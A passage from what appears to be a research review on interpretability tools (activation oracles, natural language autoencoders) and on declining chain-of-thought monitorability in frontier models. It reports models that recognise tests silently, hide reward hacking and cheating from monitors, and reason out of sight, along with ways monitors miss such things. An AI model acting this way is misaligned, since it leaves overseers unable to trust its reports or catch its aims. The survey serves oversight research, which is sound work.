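Here r is the oracle's activation, h is the target's, the bars mean length, and s is a strength that is normally 1. Suppose r is (3, 4), which has length 5, and h is (0, 2). The direction of h is (0, 1), so with s = 1 the oracle continues with (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The oracle learns to use these additions by training on about a million examples that pair activations with the desired output.

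Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on models each hiding one of 20 words. The oracles wrote the correct word in 22% to 43% of trials. Without the activations, they could have been right at most 5% of the time, because their input would have been the same for every word. Bersia and Gaintseva got better results with an oracle that read activations from the model's whole reply. It named the word 93% of the time when the model gave hints and still did well when the model wrote uninformative text.

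One weakness of an oracle is that the question may suggest an answer. If an overseer asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible reply without reading much from the activation.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no question. It uses two models, both made from copies of the target. An activation verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training has four steps:

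1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and describes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The verbaliser describes new activations, this time without any examples to copy.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds each activation from its description, and a program measures the squared distance between the original and the copy.
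4. The verbaliser gets a higher reward for descriptions that led to closer copies, and the reconstructor is adjusted to reduce its error. The process then repeats from step 2.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

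Steps 2 to 4 don't directly reward descriptions for being true, and the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the first step, the descriptions became garbled while the scores rose. The researchers checked the finished versions for a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

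The descriptions also have some causal connection to the target's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to Claude's own activations. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

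### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the user's message. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The pattern was similar in four other conversations, each with a different language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, and they then found such examples.

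In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this explanation. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, but not that it had planned to deceive.

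The most important finding for oversight in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) was that Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise tests without saying so. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. The rate was 16% on an evaluation of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

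Counting a response when only one description mentions a test makes false alarms more likely. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of responses would be flagged (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate in real conversations suggests that errors are rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers changed the model's activations to make it more or less likely to suspect a test. When they made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one. But these checks show only that the measure rises and falls with suspicion, so a rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model believed it was being tested 26% of the time.

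Sampling can also miss relevant passages. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own text did, apparently because few of the 50 sampled tokens came from the passage where it expressed its suspicion. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

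### A false description can still work

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether good reconstruction depends on a true description. The study used the reconstructor of one released autoencoder to check which of two descriptions produced a copy closer to the real activation. The right description produced the closer copy in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. But when the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one false claim added, the right one produced the closer copy only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

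Human readers would probably do worse, because they can't compare a description with the activation. But Denamganaï counted the verbaliser's own description as the true one, and such descriptions often already contain errors, which may have made the comparison less clear.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training can even fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal", when correct, rules out the last two. But the reconstructor must output a single vector of length 1. If it outputs (1, 0), its squared error is 0 for one of the remaining possibilities and 4 for the other, an average of 2. Without the description, the same output has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbaliser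 gets no reward for adding the word "horizontal".

### What the transcript already shows

An overseer normally has the conversation that produced the activations, so a description of them is most useful when it adds information that the conversation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions revealed facts such as a user's occupation, and they acknowledge that a language model given the full conversation would probably do well on all these tests. The scores can therefore show that one autoencoder is better than another, but not that an overseer needs either.

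The secret-word tests are more convincing because the word never appears in the text. Anthropic's auditing game is also harder to win by reading the transcript. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI investigator had to find the motive behind dozens of the model's odd habits. With an autoencoder, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

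But this autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned from the documents that described the flaws and may have named the motive partly from that knowledge. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Millicent Li and others as evidence that descriptions can reflect what the verbaliser already knows. The investigator could still use the clue, but it is weaker evidence that the tool read the motive from the activations.

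### Invented details and blind spots

Lek and colleagues split the descriptions from four released autoencoders into separate claims and had another model check each claim against the text the target model had read. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

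The same descriptions still conveyed the general meaning well. A judge that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend confirming important findings with another method.

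Some claims that the text doesn't support may still describe the activation accurately, because a model predicting what comes next might represent a name the text hasn't mentioned yet. That can't explain three incompatible names for one person, though. The bigger problem is that these checks cover only claims about the text. Nobody knows how often claims about a model's plans or suspicions are wrong, and those are the claims an overseer most wants to check.

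The effect of training on confabulation is also unclear. In Anthropic's Claude autoencoders, the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open-weight models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved.

A tool can also fail to report something that is present in a model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles read a model worse after training on that model's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model recovered the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding that same word. A probe could still find the word in the activations of the oracle that failed to report it. The oracle had apparently learned not to report a concept that was always present during its training.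 An overseer who relied on it would therefore depend on what a second model had learned to report.

The choice of layer can have a similar effect. One oracle that Torrielli and colleagues tested was right 41% of the time when it read a layer three-quarters of the way through the network, but only 6% of the time when it read the middle layer. In the auditing game, the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring system whose flaws the model was exploiting. A tool's failure to find hidden information is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

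### An answer without a confidence level

Oracles rarely report that they can't read an activation. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways to estimate whether an oracle's answer was right. They prompted the oracle for a numerical confidence, sampled 20 answers and measured how often the most common one appeared, and had the oracle score each of the 20 possible words. The table gives each method's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

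| Oracle | Stated number | Agreement among 20 answers | Scoring the possible words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave "100" almost every time. In one case, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer about a hidden word, while agreement among samples gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

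Scoring the possible words also raised accuracy, from 22% to 59% for Gemma-2-9B. In free text, the oracle often wrote generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the real answer. But an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no list of possible answers to score. Checking agreement among samples doesn't need such a list, and could at least help the auditor decide which answers to check first.

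### Attempts to make descriptions more reliable

Lek and colleagues changed the reward that trains the verbaliser. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a copy of the activation blurred by random noise, and it has to remove the noise. A description can now earn a reward for partial information. For example, if the blurred copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" is enough to identify (1, 0) as the original. Compared with ordinary training, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for a Qwen model, from 78% to 61% for a Gemma model and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, another open model. The descriptions remained about as useful, but most of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

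*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents AVPO, a method that uses a model's activations to rebuild the text the model had read, without seeing any question about it. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text, so a person can inspect what it relied on. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the best score for recovering the gist rose from 45.4% with earlier methods to 62.5%, and the best score for details from 53.1% to 62.4%. The rebuilt texts were often repetitive. In 37% of outputs from the version with the highest gist score, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats. AVPO is also designed to recover what the model read, which an overseer usually already has.

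Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used existing autoencoders to describe how fine-tuning changed a model. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other and had the autoencoder's verbaliser describe the difference. To check that a verbaliser can describe the result of a subtraction, they tested it on word analogies such as king − man + woman. The descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

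This approach recovered the secret word from most models trained to hide one, even from activations recorded before the user's message began. It was less successful at detecting emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. It detected this better than a method that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing tools. Still, it gives developers a way to look for changes that a fine-tuned model doesn't report.

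Denamganaï suggests adding false rival descriptions to a verbaliser's training and rewarding the verbaliser partly for ruling them out. No published result yet shows whether this would make claims about a model's plans more accurate.

### Hiding the answer from the tool as well as the transcript

A better test would use secrets that neither the transcript nor the tool contains. Researchers could train copies of a current frontier model to pursue different hidden aims during long tasks, and keep some copies unchanged as controls. They would build the tool from the original model, so it could not already contain the aims, and the people using it would not know them. The researchers would also use a strong language model to look for the same aims in the transcripts alone, with the same amount of compute, and ask the altered models directly about their aims.

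Each tool would have to give a confidence level with every claim. Judges who knew the aims would compare the claims with alternatives that differed in one detail, such as which supplier a model favoured. The researchers would then edit the description of the aim, rebuild the activation from the edited version and check whether the model's behaviour changed to match, as Claude's rhyme did when "rabbit" was changed to "mouse".

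If the tool found aims that the transcript reader missed, and rarely reported such aims in the unchanged copies, an overseer could use it to check a model that might be concealing something. If the transcript reader did just as well, the tool's descriptions would mainly be a convenient way to form hypotheses, and developers would have little reason to use them in routine monitoring.

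## Do stronger models leave less of their reasoning in writing?

A transcript is useful to an overseer only if the model keeps writing its reasoning down. OpenAI warned that this was becoming less true when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to The Stack, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 position paper and worked at OpenAI at the time, was "deeply worried" by the trend and saw no good substitute for reading the reasoning.

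AISI sees a similar trend in the models it tests before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) gives an example of what overseers could lose. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

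### Timing the reasoning that nobody can read

How much a model needs to write depends on how much it can work out without writing. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this for 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. They gave the models questions from 43 benchmarks and did not let them write any reasoning before the answer. They also estimated how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times came from existing data or small trials with people, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest.

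They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. But the length of software tasks that models could do with written reasoning had doubled about every six months. Ward and colleagues explain that most gains since GPT-4 had come from written reasoning. Up to GPT-5.5, stronger models could do more without writing, but the hardest tasks they could do increasingly depended on it.

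Astra was much better at working without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports its results on 37 of the benchmarks and estimates that its time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. AISI estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. Ward and colleagues had expected a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030.

The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right without written steps.

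| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

These scores are firmer evidence of a jump than the horizon estimate is. Astra got at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so the suite had too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The fitted curve gave a horizon of 150 minutes, but this fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That assumption is plausible, since Astra failed most of the much shorter sudokus, but the lower estimate depends largely on it.

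Astra can also fail at tasks shorter than its 19-minute horizon and succeed at longer ones. The fitted curve, where s is about 0.55, predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a minute and a half, and 26% of the time on two-hour tasks. Across the 16 benchmarks that allowed a separate estimate, its horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions.

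Memorisation could inflate the scores, because a model that has seen a question in training may not need to work out the answer. Some of the benchmarks, including GPQA, have been public for years. Ward and colleagues withhold their datasets to keep them out of training, but they acknowledge that some questions in the suite test factual recall. Memorisation is less likely to explain Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten look-ups, where each step depends on the one before.

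Astra could also use meaningless text. Its score in competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points when the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt. The numbers contained nothing about the problem, but they gave the network more positions at which to calculate. So even when a text is long, the reasoning may not be in the words.

These tests measure how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. In practice it may do less, since models often write out reasoning they could do invisibly. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of hidden reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to make complex long-term plans to gain power. They expected 25 minutes' worth to allow much more subversion, and Astra may already have reached that level.

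### Running the same layers twice

Part of Astra's improvement may come from recurrent depth, the reported design that set off the public dispute in September. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* explains the idea using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model with 22 layers. The model passes its activations through all 22 layers, then runs the output through the same layers again. It does 44 layers' worth of computation but stores the parameters for only 22.

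Running a model's layers more than once for each word weakens the serial-computation argument, because the model can do more steps in each pass. The four-layer toy model described earlier had to write 249 intermediate numbers to do a thousand squarings. If it ran its layers twice for each word, it could do eight squarings per pass and would have to write only 124.

The loop ends before the model chooses a word, so running the layers twice only doubles the number of hidden steps per word. But a developer can add more loops without storing more parameters. ByteDance's Ouro model runs 48 layers four times, which is equivalent to 192 layers. Other designs use more loops for some words than for others. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two loops, however, because further loops brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

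OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra uses this design. Raschka thinks it highly likely, but notes that Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's would also fit an ordinary model with more layers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt's first reaction, which was that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

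### Why the record is getting worse

Kahn reports that Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues published evidence on those reasons. They studied how well models reason without written steps, which affects whether they need to write their reasoning down, and how well they can control the text of their reasoning, which affects whether an overseer can trust it.

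Pachocki and colleagues found that better pretraining and some architectural changes produced the gains in unwritten reasoning mentioned earlier, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write in their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had found little such control in March 2026, but newer models have more. Pachocki and colleagues call the measures of unwritten reasoning and control imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

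The pretraining result is the most troubling, because it concerns something every developer tries to improve. Developers measure pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, and N is the number of words. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can later do more without written reasoning. One possible reason is that people often write down a result without showing how they reached it, so a model that predicts their text well must learn to reach the result in a single pass.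 But the evidence is correlational, and models with lower perplexity often differ in size and design too.

Raschka offers a more reassuring explanation, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), which is that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs a shorter scratchpad. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and that nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret. This may explain why Astra writes less, but it can't be the whole reason for the fall in monitorability, because Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, according to the system card as quoted by The Stack.

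Developers can also damage the record by grading how the reasoning looks. OpenAI has a policy against this, but discovered in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts that conclusion. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models. The reviewer also tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the grading had made the models suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying things, and thought OpenAI's evidence did not address this possibility.

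Google found a clearer effect in a small experimental training run, according to a passage from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run graded the model's reasoning, and the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the text rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This was one small run, but the comparison makes it likely that the grading caused the change.

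Training can still put pressure on a model's reasoning when the grader sees only the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model to write safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe too. It also points out that, because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe answer more likely, so the reward for the answer reinforces both. The paper proposes two remedies, which gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

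Outsiders can't separate these causes for Astra, because OpenAI may have changed several things at once. Pretraining is a good explanation for the long-term trend, since the horizon had been rising for seven years before the reports about recurrent depth. It explains the latest jump less clearly. At the earlier pace, going from 3 to 19 minutes would have taken about 2.7 years, but Astra appeared about five months after the data behind that trend ended. A change in architecture could account for some of the difference, as could better training or the uncertainty in both estimates. To find out, OpenAI could train two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, to the same perplexity, then compare how well each performs without written reasoning.

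### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Some training has the opposite effect. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, and each one earns

reward = (1 / length) × [log P(output after its own reasoning) − log (average P(output) after all the chains)]

where length is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose the model writes four chains of thought about the antibiotic question and answers "nitrofurantoin" after the first. For simplicity, count that answer as a single token. The model gives it a probability of 80% after the first chain, and 20%, 10% and 10% after the others. The average is 30%, so the first chain earns log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer had been equally likely after every chain, the reward would have been 0.

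A model could earn this reward by inventing a code, so the method also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. Because training uses no monitor, the model does not learn to satisfy or evade a particular one.

The researchers first made GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning shorter, which lowered its monitorability on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their method then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which neither stage of training had covered, it recovered only 24%.

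They also tested a small coding model that had learned to cheat without showing it in its reasoning. After the new training, a monitor caught 37.4% of its cheating, up from 1.4%, with only slightly more false alarms. The model also cheated in 27% of cases, down from 86%.

Reasoning can earn the reward without being faithful to what caused the answer. For example, "I will answer nitrofurantoin" predicts the answer perfectly, even if the model chose it because of a pharmacist's recommendation that the reasoning never mentions. The method should therefore do more to show what a model is about to do than why.

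Monitorability can also improve without a reward designed for it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with rewards for correct answers and the right format, and tracked their scores on OpenAI's monitorability metric, which runs from 0 to 1. Most of the improvement came early. With mathematics training, the score rose by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps and did not exceed that peak in the next 500. Training on instruction-following tasks gave the largest early gain, 0.17, and also helped when it came after other training.

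Better task performance did not reliably bring better monitorability, and sometimes one improved while the other got worse. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests developers may be able to improve one without sacrificing the other. But the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and their reasoning was consistently less monitorable on harder test questions. The gains in monitorability also came mainly from more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt. The answers did not depend more strongly on the written reasoning, so a higher score did not mean that the reasoning had become a more accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

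A more direct approach would be to limit how much a model can compute between words. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training models to stop partway through their layers when the next word is easy to predict. This is roughly the reverse of recurrent depth, since the model would use fewer layers for some words and have to put more of its reasoning into text. The researchers expect this to make models easier to monitor, but developers would have to accept wordier models while they are trying to make reasoning shorter and cheaper.
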